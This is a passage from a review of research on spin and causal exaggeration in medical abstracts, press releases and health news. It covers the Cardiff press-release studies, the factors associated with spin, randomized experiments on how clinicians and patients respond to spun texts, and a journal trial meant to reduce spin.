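An independent Dutch team, Schat, Bossema and colleagues, found the same link. Only 6% of news stories exaggerated the conclusion or causal claim when the press release had not, and stories were 16 times as likely to do so when it had.

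The percentages depend on how finely the scale divides causal language. In a later experiment, readers did not consistently rank "might", "linked to" and "associated with" in order of strength, so the Cardiff group merged those levels. With the simpler scale, the rate for the 2011 university releases falls from 33% to 19%, but the link between releases and news remains (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*).

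The findings on animal research also held up in the 2019 replication. News stories exaggerated in 72% of cases when the press release did and 9% when it did not. But the share of releases that exaggerated had fallen from 36% to 21%. Bratton and colleagues think the likely reason is the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, a 2014 agreement in which most of the universities promised to mention animal research in their press releases. Researchers and press officers had told Bratton's team they sometimes left animals out to avoid identifying the laboratories. Journals' press releases exaggerated in only 11% of cases in 2011, which fits this explanation because journals have no laboratories to protect.

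The link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories disappeared. Stories gave exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the release did and in 60% when it did not (odds ratio 0.7, interval 0.3 to 1.5). Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure is at fault. If scientists find that people who eat chocolate have less of some disease, a responsible press officer may add that nobody should eat too much chocolate. The coders had to count such a warning as exaggeration because it was not in the paper. Advice may also change because scientists write for doctors and journalists write for patients, so "doctors should consider" can reasonably become "ask your doctor".

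The replication also used three levels of advice instead of the original's four, with no category for implicit advice, which may have affected the result. Only 74 releases qualified for the analysis, compared with 213 in 2014.

Researchers still use the Cardiff scale, sometimes in a much cruder form. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) studied 61 releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people with repeated head impacts. They scored each word on a list 0, 1 or 2 for causal strength, then compared each release's average score with that of the abstract. By this measure, 39 (64%) used more causal language than the abstract.

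The average score of single words is a poor measure of what a text claims. "Effect" gets two points even in "no effect", and "reduced" gets two points whether it describes a result or a fact about the patients. The release with the most "severe" spin contained only one word from the list, and its abstract contained two. Human coders who compare whole statements take far longer, but they can tell a claim from a passing mention.

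### Coverage and caveats

A press officer might exaggerate in the hope of more coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +22 percentage points. The figures were 59% and 52% for advice (−6 to +21) and 50% and 43% for animal findings (−13 to +27). None of these differences is significant, but the intervals don't rule out an advantage of about 20 points for the exaggerated releases.

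Later results are mixed. Bratton and colleagues found that in 2014 and 2015, releases with exaggerated causal claims were almost exactly as likely to get news coverage as others (57% against 56%). Among the 2011 journal releases, those with exaggerated advice were covered less often than others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims were covered more often (66% against 49%, interval for the difference −1 to +35 points). Combining the 2011 university and journal releases gives 60% against 49% for causal claims, a difference of about 11 points (interval roughly −1 to +22). Schat and colleagues did find an advantage in the Netherlands, where exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely as others to make the news (interval 1.02 to 2.04).

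Exaggeration brought no clear advantage in news coverage, though it may have brought some. A figure in the 2016 article is nevertheless titled "No Effect of press release exaggeration on news uptake", which treats a nonsignificant difference as proof of no difference. Coders of trial abstracts look for this same fault.

Across university and journal releases combined, Sumner and colleagues found caveats in only 14% of those about observational findings. Of the releases with a caveat, 63% received news coverage, compared with 47% of those without (interval for the difference 3 to 29 points). Among releases that gave advice, 48% of those with a caveat and 56% of those without received coverage, a difference that chance could easily produce. Journalists often kept the caveats they received. When a release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with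 10% when the release had none.

These figures are reassuring for a press officer who wants to add a caveat, but they don't show that caveats attract journalists. Press officers may have included caveats mainly when they already expected strong interest. Sumner and colleagues also point out that journalists might ignore caveats more often if every release had one.

### Do exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news?

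The main finding has the same problem, because all these comparisons are observational. By the standard the Cardiff coders apply to other scientists, such comparisons cannot show that exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might each read a paper that is easy to exaggerate and independently overstate it in the same way.

There is good evidence that journalists worked from the releases. In the 2014 sample, 87% of the stories appeared within a day of the release. Of the stories with quotations, 72% contained one identical to a quotation in the release. Facts missing from the releases provide stronger evidence. When the release gave the number of participants, 57% of the stories repeated it exactly, but when the release left it out, only 2 of 89 stories gave the exact number, even though it was in the paper.

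Journalists therefore probably copied much of the exaggeration too, but a more careful release would not necessarily have produced a more careful story. Sumner and colleagues suggest that small exaggerations can arise because direct language takes fewer words. "Boosts" fits into a headline better than "is associated with higher levels of", so an editor might choose it whatever the release said. The sample also contains only news about studies that had a press release, so it provides no evidence about how journalists treat papers they find themselves.

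The method may also create part of the association. Coders judge the release and the story against the same paper, so if the paper makes an unconditional causal claim, neither can go beyond it and the two automatically agree. Bratton and colleagues avoided most of this problem in 2020 by excluding observational papers that already made causal claims, an estimated 40% of the total. Among the rest, 69% of stories overstated the finding when the release did and 16% when it did not, an odds ratio of 12. The link is therefore real, though perhaps weaker than the earlier odds ratios of 20 and 24 suggest. To find out whether changing a release changes the news, researchers have to randomize the wording of releases, as the Cardiff group later did in a trial.

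## What spin and exaggeration are associated with

Researchers can't randomly assign scientists to a sponsor or a journal, so to find out why people overstate results, they usually code published texts and look for features associated with spin. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, 19 looked for such features, including funding, authorship, journal and study design. A nonsignificant primary outcome was the only feature significantly associated with spin in several of them.

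### Industry funding

The most obvious possible cause of spin is money from companies that sell the treatment. Direct evidence of motive is rare, but Vedula and colleagues found some in internal company documents about the drug gabapentin. One email had the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the lead investigator of a study. As Chiu and colleagues recount, two of the five studies in an analysis made the overall results look bad, and the writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

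Comparisons of many papers are less clear about whether industry sponsorship is associated with spin. Chiu and colleagues combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found spin 1.08 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in others (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). The interval is compatible with a rate about a third higher in industry-sponsored studies, although Chiu and colleagues write that these studies were "no more likely" to have spin.

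Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published the same year and also co-authored by Bero, points the other way. In industry-sponsored drug and device studies, the conclusions agreed with the results 0.83 times as often as in other studies (interval 0.70 to 0.98). For example, if conclusions matched results in 80% of the other studies, they would match in about 66% of the industry-sponsored ones, and mismatches would rise from 20% to 34%. Some researchers define spin as this kind of mismatch, so the two reviews overlap in what they measure. But the Cochrane estimate comes from only six papers, and the upper end of its interval is close to 1.

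Even the direction of the association differs between individual samples. The table combines figures on abstract conclusions from three samples described earlier with those from *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013).

| Texts with spin | Industry funding | Nonprofit funding |
|---|---|---|
| Wound care trials | 8 of 9 (89%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Pilot trials of hip and knee replacement | 22 of 23 (96%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
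| Press releases about randomized trials | 15 of 33 (45%) | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| Myeloma trials | 14 of 54 (26%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

Chance could easily produce the first three differences. The funding categories also vary. For the press releases and the myeloma trials, the industry column includes trials with mixed funding, but for wound care it does not. Adding the four wound care trials with mixed funding, only one of which had spin, would lower the wound care industry rate from 89% to 69%. The nonprofit column for press releases includes trials that did not report their funding.

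The psychiatry sample is weak evidence that funding makes no difference, though it is often cited for that claim. Jellison and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.0, but the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.2 because only 12 of their 116 trials reported industry funding. According to the journal's press release, reproduced in Medical Xpress' *'Spin' found in over half of clinical trial abstracts* (2019), 10 of the 65 trials with spin had some industry funding. If those were 10 of the same 12 trials, the odds ratio would be about 4.5, so the figures in the release and the abstract are probably based on different ways of counting funding.

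In the myeloma trials, nonprofit funding was no longer significantly associated with spin after Singstock and colleagues adjusted for the primary outcome and several other features. Their explanation is that researchers with a clear positive result have less reason to spin it. The primary outcome was significant in 30 of the 37 trials with only industry funding but in 5 of the 12 with only nonprofit funding, perhaps because nonprofit trials are more often too small to detect an effect.

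The primary outcome probably doesn't explain the whole gap, however. If 64% of trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and 20% of trials with significant ones had spin regardless of funding, about 45% of the nonprofit trials and 32% of the others would have had it. That difference is only a third of the actual gap. The rest may be due to chance, since there were only 12 nonprofit trials, or to other differences between the trials.

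Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, also found more spin in trials without industry money. They examined 52 cancer trials that had failed to show that a new treatment was no worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. The odds of spin were 5.2 times as high in trials without for-profit funding (interval 1.2 to 22). The explanation for the myeloma trials can't apply here, because all 52 trials had missed their primary outcome. Ito's team suggest that trials with outside money may be better organized to check what goes into the report. They treat the finding only as a hypothesis, because a stepwise procedure picked funding and one other factor from a list of more than a dozen.

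Consistent with this idea, spin in the myeloma trials was less common in reports that acknowledged a professional medical writer (23%) than in the rest (47%), and most of the trials with such writers had industry funding. But Singstock's team did not adjust this comparison for the trials' results.

Studies may also miss an effect of industry money when researchers don't disclose payments. Khan and colleagues found no association between spin in cardiology trials and either funding or the authors' declared conflicts of interest. But they point out that researchers often fail to declare financial ties, and that those who fail to do so may include researchers prone to spin.

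### Results, study size, journal and design

Spin's link with nonsignificant primary outcomes is the most consistent finding, but part of it comes from how the codebooks define spin. Several of the faults that Singstock and colleagues looked for, such as blaming a null result on the trial's design, can occur only if the trial misses its primary outcome. Yavchitz and colleagues adapted the definition to cover all trials and found no such link in press releases. They found spin in 46% of releases about trials whose primary outcomes were all nonsignificant and in 48% of the others.

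Yavchitz's team found more spin in press releases about trials with fewer than 112 participants (63%, compared with 31% for larger trials) and about trials in specialized journals (58%, compared with 34% for general medical journals). Readers of the releases also overrated the treatment more often when the trial was small (46%, compared with 9% for larger trials).

Neither feature was still associated with spin in the release after adjustment for spin in the paper's abstract, but trial size may still matter. If researchers with small, inconclusive trials tend to spin their abstracts and press officers then copy them, trial size would affect the release through the abstract, and adjusting for the abstract would remove that effect. An analysis of spin in the abstracts would be a better test.

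Evidence conflicts on which comparators (the treatments or placebos against which trials test new treatments) are associated with more spin. Medical Xpress reported that spin in the psychiatry sample was more common when researchers compared a treatment with a placebo or usual care. In cardiology, Khan and colleagues found more spin in abstracts when the comparator was another drug than when it was standard care.

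Khan's team tested whether seven features, including the comparator and the journal, were associated with the level of spin in the abstract and in the main text. Four of these 14 tests were significant, but no feature was significant for both the abstract and the main text. For example, abstracts in the Journal of the American College of Cardiology had more spin than those in JAMA or the New England Journal of Medicine, but spin in the main text did not differ significantly between journals. Editors may differ in how strictly they treat abstracts, or the result may be due to chance. Khan and colleagues call it exploratory.

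*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* used an LLM to classify all 663 abstracts, which makes study designs easier to compare than when each has its own codebook. The LLM identified possible or probable spin in 43.5% of abstracts about randomized trials and 49.3% of those about meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. After adjustment for treatment type and publication year, the odds of spin were 0.58 times as high for trials as for meta-analyses (interval 0.39 to 0.88). Better methods may also be associated with less spin within a single design. In trials of robotic physiotherapy, Tier and colleagues found fewer faults in the abstracts of higher-quality trials.

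### Peer reviewers

Peer reviewers are supposed to catch overstatement before publication. In 2016, Lazarus and colleagues examined how well reviewers had done this for 128 non-randomized studies of treatments in BioMed Central journals, by reading the reviewers' comments and comparing each abstract's conclusions before and after review.

Reviewers identified at least one example of spin in 70 of the manuscripts (55%). They pointed out 123 examples, and the authors completely deleted 82 of them. But in 97 of the 128 reports (76%), reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusions. For 19 articles (15%), reviewers asked the authors to add spin, and in 11 cases (9%) the authors did.

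Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, studied a more demanding kind of review. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder, must publish a full report on every project it pays for. Its editors can ask for repeated revisions, but they can't reject a report. Editors and reviewers identified spin in 55 of 64 draft reports (86%). The authors changed 38 of these and gave a satisfactory argument against changing another nine. The title's claim that review "reduces" spin is based on these responses, since nobody recoded the final reports.

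Of the journal articles from the same projects, 44 were ones to which the reviewers' criticisms could have applied, and 27 of these (61%) contained the spin the reviewers had identified. The proportion was about the same for articles accepted before the authors received the criticism (63%) and after (58%). Perhaps scientists write more boldly for journals because journals can reject their work. But some of the later articles may already have been submitted when the criticism arrived.

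### Press officers and the scientists they quote

Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 19 of the 40 press releases by press officers (48%) and in 14 of the 30 from companies or institutions (47%). These similar rates do not suggest that press officers are the main source of hype, but with so few releases, a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction remains possible.

Scientists also contribute to the tone. Of the 70 releases, 58 quoted the paper's authors or outside commentators. The quotations emphasized the results in 30 of these (52%), with remarks such as "this work paves the way for further study", and were more moderate in 22 (38%). Researchers also approve most university releases, so it is hard to blame the press office alone.

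Press officers might still exaggerate because they believe it wins coverage, even though the Cardiff group found no clear advantage. Most of what is known about press officers' views comes from that group's informal contacts with them. Bratton and colleagues discussed the problem with press office teams and report that many welcomed the research and wanted to communicate carefully. The researchers believe that most exaggeration is unintended and comes from a wish to be "impactful, clear and accessible". Their impression is plausible, but they were planning a trial with these press officers, who might answer differently in a confidential survey.

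Some press officers and researchers left mice out of press releases to protect their laboratories, but a coder could easily mistake this for an attempt to make the finding seem more important. British institutions declared in 2012, two years before the Concordat, that they would be open about animal research. Between the 2011 and 2014–2015 samples, exaggerated conclusions about humans became about two fifths less common in university releases, while exaggerated causal claims became only about a fifth less common. The difference suggests that something specific to animal research had changed.

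The timing leaves some doubt about how much the Concordat contributed, because most universities in the sample signed it from May 2014 onwards, and half of the sampling period was January to June 2014. Comparing releases from before and after each university signed would test this better. Still, an appeal for less hype would have done little to change a practice people had adopted for security.

### Brevity and automatic generalization

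The pressure to be brief can favour direct wording in headlines, and it also affects abstracts and press releases. The psychiatry researchers mention the "limited amount of time and space" authors have to capture a reader's attention, and Bratton and colleagues think the need for short, compelling statements makes it easy to overstate findings by accident.

The need to be brief doesn't fully explain spin and exaggeration. Tier and colleagues found no significant difference in spin between abstracts of different lengths. Bratton's team found that the rate of causal overstatement in a sample of university and BMJ press releases fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, although releases still had to be short. Caution can also take little space. "Drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is only one word longer than "Drinking wine increases cancer risk."

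Peters, Krauss and Braganza, in *Generalization bias in science* (2022), suggest that exaggeration can start before anyone begins to write, because scientists draw broad conclusions automatically and so often generalize without intending to and without enough evidence. A psychologist who has tested 40 students might write that "people" behave in a certain way without considering whether the result applies to anyone else. This account differs from the usual view, in which scientists consider whether a result from their sample would hold for other people before deciding how broad a conclusion to draw.

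They support this account with existing findings from several branches of cognitive science. If they are right, removing the rewards for bold claims would not be enough, and scientists would also need training or prompts to counteract the habit of generalizing automatically. Ambition and this habit both lead to broader conclusions, so readers can't tell from a published sentence which was at work. The account explains why a scientist extends a result from students to everyone, but not why one whose trial failed writes about a favourable secondary outcome instead.

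### Careers, publication and machines

Ambition explains that second case better. Khan and colleagues suggest that researchers emphasize the positive because papers in leading journals bring promotion and grants, and these journals are more likely to publish positive findings. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Chiu and colleagues recommend studying how research culture and incentives encourage spin, not only the characteristics of individual authors and papers.

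The same preference for positive findings can also create misleading associations, because nearly all these researchers coded only published papers. Ito and colleagues found more spin in reports on novel treatments and noted that a negative result for a treatment not yet in use may never be published. If spin helps such reports get published, the published reports on novel treatments would contain more spin than those on familiar ones, even if researchers had spun both equally often in their manuscripts. Detecting this would require following trials from registration onwards and including the reports that journals rejected.

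Several of these explanations depend on a person or institution having something to gain or protect. An LLM has no promotion or grant at stake and no laboratory to hide, although the company that built it or the person instructing it may have such interests. Other causes can affect software more directly. A user can ask for a summary too short to include the qualifications. An LLM could also learn from the papers in its training data to generalize too broadly, even if the mental process that Peters and colleagues describe is unique to humans.

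## Experiments on how readers respond to spin

Counting spin doesn't show whether readers believe it. Yavchitz's team found that people who read press releases rated treatments more favourably than people who read the papers. But press releases also leave out most of a trial's methods and results, so spin may not explain the whole difference. To isolate the effect of spin, researchers need to compare two texts about the same trial that differ mainly in spin.

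### The paired-text design

Boutron's group, which had defined spin in 2010, built such pairs for a randomized trial called SPIIN, published in 2014. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, the researchers chose 30 published abstracts about cancer treatments, all with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion. They classed the level of spin as high in the ten abstracts whose conclusions did not acknowledge the nonsignificant result, and as low in the other 20.

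One researcher then followed set rules to rewrite each abstract without spin, and another checked the result. The breast cancer abstract discussed earlier, with its "treatment A" and "comparator B", comes from one of these pairs of original and rewritten abstracts.

The researchers hid the treatment names in both versions, because a cancer specialist who recognised a drug might answer from experience. They also removed author and journal names and kept the two versions within 25 words of each other in length. A computer randomly assigned each reader one version of one abstract, so that optimistic and sceptical readers would be spread evenly between the groups. Readers knew only that they were taking part in a survey about interpreting abstracts. Many would have guessed its purpose if they had seen both versions.

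Matching the length has a drawback, because a researcher who cuts a favourable secondary result may have to put something in its place. In the breast cancer pair, this included the number of deaths, so people who read the version without spin got different facts as well as more neutral wording. Comparing a spun abstract with a well-reported one is realistic, but it can't show how much of any effect comes from the wording alone.

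### The SPIIN trial

The 300 readers were clinicians who had published or run trials, or who reviewed applications for French national research grants. Half read an abstract with spin and half read one without, so each of the 60 texts had five readers. They answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10, starting with whether they thought treatment A would benefit patients. The mean scores below come from The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, which mistakenly describes the abstracts with spin as the rewritten ones.

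| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | .03 |
| How rigorous were the methods? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | .029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | .061 |

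Readers of the spun abstracts thought the treatment was more likely to help, even though they thought the trial was less rigorous. Perhaps they noticed something wrong with the report but did not discount its message enough. They were also more interested in reading the full article, where they might have found the main result reported properly.

The difference of 0.71 points in perceived benefit is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the spun abstract would give the higher rating roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of one point.

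Both averages are also well below the middle of the scale, so the typical reader doubted that the treatment would help, with or without spin. The clinicians were not asked whether they would prescribe it. The trial therefore shows that spin can shift the opinions of experienced researchers a little, but not that it changes what patients receive. However, two thirds of the abstracts had only a low level of spin, so the average may understate the effect of the worst cases.

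A high rating may also be correct. The breast cancer trial compared the treatment with another drug, and a treatment that works about as well as an effective drug benefits patients. The difference between the groups shows that the reporting influenced readers, but not which group was closer to the truth.

### Why later trials with clinicians disagree

Shinohara and six colleagues in Japan (2017) wanted to know how much of the effect comes from the abstract's conclusion. They made two versions of five abstracts of psychiatric trials, changing only the conclusions. If an abstract did not report the primary outcome clearly, they added the missing information to both versions. They then asked primary care doctors to rate how beneficial the treatment was, again from 0 to 10, and analysed 567 replies.

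Overstated conclusions made no detectable difference to perceived benefit. The mean was 4.10 with an overstated conclusion and 4.18 without one, and the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 0.28 points. This null result is more informative than many because the trial was large enough to exclude even the modest effect the researchers were looking for.

The doctors did notice the overstatement, rating the validity of the overstated conclusions 0.97 points lower than that of the rewritten ones (interval 0.59 to 1.36). Although 42% said they usually read the conclusion first, 63% said they had relied mostly on the results section to answer the questions, and 16% on the conclusion. Shinohara's team concludes that well-read doctors can see past an overstated conclusion if the abstract reports the primary outcome properly.

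That explanation is plausible, but some of the "overstated" conclusions were very mild. According to one, there was "strong evidence" that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes, with possible small improvements in sleep and mood. According to another, the treatment had not improved symptoms of depression. About two fifths of the doctors read one of these two abstracts, in either its original or its rewritten version, and they could hardly have been misled about the main result. The trial is weaker evidence about abstracts that hide a failed primary outcome, a problem the researchers had also deliberately removed by adding the missing results.

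If the true effects in SPIIN and the Japanese trial were equal, chance would produce a gap this large between their results only about 4% of the time. The two trials therefore probably measured different things. In SPIIN, spin could affect every section of the abstract, while the Japanese doctors always saw an accurate results section. The readers also differed, but it would be surprising if doctors with little research experience were harder to mislead than people who run trials. The Japanese volunteers were unusually interested in research, though. Only 11% of those invited opened the survey, and 65% of the participants had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine.

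A trial with physiotherapists in clinical practice, *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021), found a much larger effect than SPIIN. Khanpara and Prakash took one published abstract with a nonsignificant primary outcome and rewrote it without spin. Physiotherapists who read the original rated the benefit at 6.1 out of 10, and those who read the rewrite rated it at 4.3, a difference of 1.8 points (interval 0.8 to 2.8). Khanpara and Prakash suggest that clinicians may be too optimistic about new treatments, have trouble with statistics, or lack practice in critical reading. But the trial used only one abstract, and its spin may have been unusually persuasive.

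In *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) invented a trial of two back pain drugs, "Naranex" and "Bulofil", and wrote four abstracts about it. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. Two abstracts gave a P value of .04 and two gave .06, with matching confidence intervals, and one abstract in each pair had spin. To add spin, the researchers wrote in the title that Naranex had improved patients' condition, and they focused on women and on patients who took their medication as prescribed.

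The 297 participants, 81% of them students, rated how strongly they agreed that Naranex is better than Bulofil, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The table shows the median ratings.

| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| P = .06 | 1 | 6 |
| P = .04 | 7 | 7 |

When the result was nonsignificant, spin moved the median almost from one end of the scale to the other. When the result was significant, spin made no difference, but the median for the plain abstract was already at the top of the scale, so spin could not have raised it. Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect. The lack of a difference therefore doesn't show that spin is harmless in reports of successful trials.

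Among readers of the plain abstracts, changing the P value from .06 to .04, with the same difference between the drugs, moved the median answer from 1 to 7. Neither answer is well founded. With P = .06, the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 2.70 points, so Naranex was more likely to be better than worse, yet most readers firmly disagreed that it was better. The plain abstract used the phrase "no statistically significant difference", or similar words, five times for various measures, and readers apparently took this to mean no difference. Spin led readers to make the opposite error instead. An abstract rewritten to remove spin can therefore still mislead people who treat significance as a yes-or-no test of whether a drug works.

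### Patients reading the news

Patients are more likely to come across research in the news than in an abstract. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) applied the paired-text design to 30 real news stories about drugs. Ten covered research on animals or cells, ten covered early trials without randomization, and ten covered later randomized trials. Each set had its own experiment with 300 participants, nearly all patients, from Inspire, an American online community. Participants judged how probable it was that the treatment "would be beneficial to patients".

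The table compares these experiments with the trials in which clinicians rated benefit on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Readers | Texts | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians (SPIIN) | 30 cancer abstracts | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.4) |
| 567 primary care doctors | 5 psychiatry abstracts | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.3) |
| Physiotherapists | 1 abstract | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) |
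| 300 patients and caregivers | 10 stories on animal or cell research | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| 300 patients and caregivers | 10 stories on early trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| 300 patients and caregivers | 10 stories on randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Spin had large effects on patients. A randomly chosen reader of a spun story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of one without spin about 70% of the time, compared with 57% in SPIIN. Patients who read the spun stories also gave more favourable answers to the other questions, including how safe the treatment was and whether doctors should offer it soon.

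Boutron and colleagues offer several reasons why the effect was larger than in SPIIN. Clinicians who run trials have more practice in interpreting results, abstracts contain less spin than news stories, and abstracts usually report the numbers a reader needs to check a claim. The last reason fits the Japanese trial, in which doctors who read a clear results section resisted the overstated conclusions.

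Besides removing spin, the researchers added warnings to every story they rewrote, which may also have contributed to the difference between the versions. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard warning was that less than 1% of drugs tested in this way are later approved for patients. The experiments can't separate the effect of these warnings from the effect of removing spin.

Even with the warnings, patients who read the rewritten stories about animal and cell research put the chance of benefit at 5.8 out of 10 on average, far above what the 1% figure would suggest. Their average was also higher than the 4.9 given by readers of the rewritten stories about randomized trials, although treatments that have reached a large trial in patients have usually passed several earlier tests. The stories covered different drugs, so that comparison is only suggestive. But removing spin doesn't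 guarantee that readers will reach an accurate view.

The participants were not typical of the public. The researchers emailed 80,763 members of Inspire to get 900 completed answers. More than 80% of the participants were women, most were over 50, and more than half said they relied on health news to make decisions about their health. The researchers randomly assigned the version each person read, so the unusual sample doesn't undermine the comparison between versions, but the effect might be larger or smaller in other groups.

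### How readers understand causal phrases

Boutron and colleagues had planned a fourth experiment, on news about observational studies of drugs, but could not find suitable stories. The Cardiff group used single headlines to test how readers understand causal wording, the usual fault in reports of observational research. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) describes four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another.

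*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which 71 people rated headlines about science, politics and sport. They gave direct statements, such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better", 75 or more out of 100 for causality. They gave about 50 to headlines in which breastfeeding "is linked to" or "is associated with" better behaviour. Their level of science education made no difference.

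Other experiments in the series tested words that soften a claim. Readers took "can make" to be weaker than "makes" but stronger than everything else. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, and rated them no higher than plain statements of association, although style guides for science writers rank "may" above the other two. Adams and colleagues concluded that readers distinguish three groups of phrases:

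- direct cause, such as "makes" or "increases"
- can cause, such as "can make" or "can increase"
- moderate cause, such as "might cause", "linked to" or "associated with"

On the seven-point scale from the 2014 press release study, a release that changed "is associated with" to "might increase" moved up two levels and counted as exaggerated. Readers would probably have taken the same message from both phrases, so the Cardiff group merged the middle levels.

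Later work reduced the scale further, to two levels, strong and cautious claims. When the Cardiff group later rewrote press releases, it used strong claims for experiments and cautious ones for correlational studies, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Caveats about causality in medical studies linked to more accurate news coverage*. A two-level scale has to classify "can" as one or the other, and Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, count it as causal when a causal verb follows.

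A two-level scale is easier to apply and closer to how people read, but it groups "might increase" with "is associated with", even though only the first necessarily raises the possibility of a cause. The finer scale is useful for checking whether a writer has changed a scientist's claim, but the two-level scale is better for estimating whether the change would mislead anyone.

Replacing "makes" with "is associated with" weakens the causal message without removing it. Scientists use "associated with" to avoid claiming causation, but its rating of 50 out of 100 means that readers still see a fair amount of causation in it.

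A more recent experiment at Arizona State University suggests that readers may make even fewer distinctions. Busch (2026) reports in *Correlation or causation?* that researchers gave people statements about the painkiller Tylenol and autism, worded as "a mere link", "increases risk" or "causes". The researchers expected agreement to fall as the wording became stronger, but people agreed with all three at similar rates, except that participants with a college degree were less likely to agree that Tylenol "causes" autism.

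This doesn't necessarily contradict the Cardiff findings, because the two groups asked different questions. Adams's participants judged how causal a headline was, while the Arizona participants said whether they agreed with a claim about a controversy that many had already heard of. Someone who is sure that Tylenol is harmless will reject all three statements, and someone who believes it causes autism may accept all three, even if both understand the wording. The result is more useful for interpreting opinion polls than for learning how readers understand an unfamiliar finding. But it suggests that careful wording may achieve little once people have made up their minds.

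### From opinions to decisions

All the trials of abstracts and news stories measured what people said immediately after reading one short text. None of the experiments tested whether the effect of spin lasted until the next day. The Japanese doctors typically spent less than three minutes on the task. In practice, a doctor may also consult a guideline, a colleague or the full paper, any of which could correct a false impression. A patient may see the same exaggerated claim in several places, which could strengthen the false impression.

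The number of texts matters as much as the number of readers. Jankowski and colleagues had nearly 300 participants but only one invented trial. They can't tell whether the title, the subgroup results or the emphatic language caused most of the effect, and they note that it may have required all three. SPIIN and the news experiments used 30 texts each, so they better show how spin affects readers in general, although the researchers selected those texts because they contained spin.

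Evidence about behaviour is much scarcer. Only two of the 35 reports in the review by Chiu and colleagues examined how spin affects readers, and one was SPIIN. The other, by Roest and colleagues, compared published articles about antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. Of the 16 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, three had spin in their published articles. FDA reviewers assess the data that companies submit, so we can't tell from their verdicts how a spun article would have affected them, although Chiu and colleagues count the study as evidence about decision-making. A direct test would be to give doctors a patient's case along with one version of an abstract and record which treatment they chose.

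## Trials of ways to reduce spin and exaggeration

Researchers have tried to stop overstatement before a journal publishes an abstract and before a press office sends out a release, and they have run a randomized trial at each point.

### Instructions to authors at BMJ Open

Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran the journal trial, *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin*, at the medical journal BMJ Open. According to MiRoR (2024), the European doctoral programme in which Ghannad worked, authors in the intervention group received the peer reviewers' comments plus instructions inviting them to check their abstract for spin and remove it. The control group received only the comments. The primary outcome was spin in the conclusion of the revised abstract.

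The team randomized 184 manuscripts but analysed only 108, 54 in each group, because manuscripts had a revised abstract to code only if the journal invited a revision. Spin remained in 31 conclusions (57%) in the group with instructions and 34 (63%) in the control group. It was therefore 6 percentage points less common with the instructions, with a 95% confidence interval from 24 points lower to 13 points higher.

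The trial didn't show a benefit, and the Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin titled its overview *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature*. But the confidence interval doesn't exclude a reduction of 24 percentage points, which would remove more than a third of the spin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 63% to 50%, a trial would need about 225 manuscripts in each group, four times as many as this one had.

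The instructions may also have been too weak. Authors changed the wording of the conclusion in 63% of the manuscripts with instructions and 48% of the others, so some probably tried to comply but left the spin in. An author who believes a claim will not recognise it as spin. General instructions don't show which sentence is at fault, and neither does a prompt that asks an LLM to be accurate. Authors also received the instructions while they were busy answering reviewers, who often miss spin themselves.

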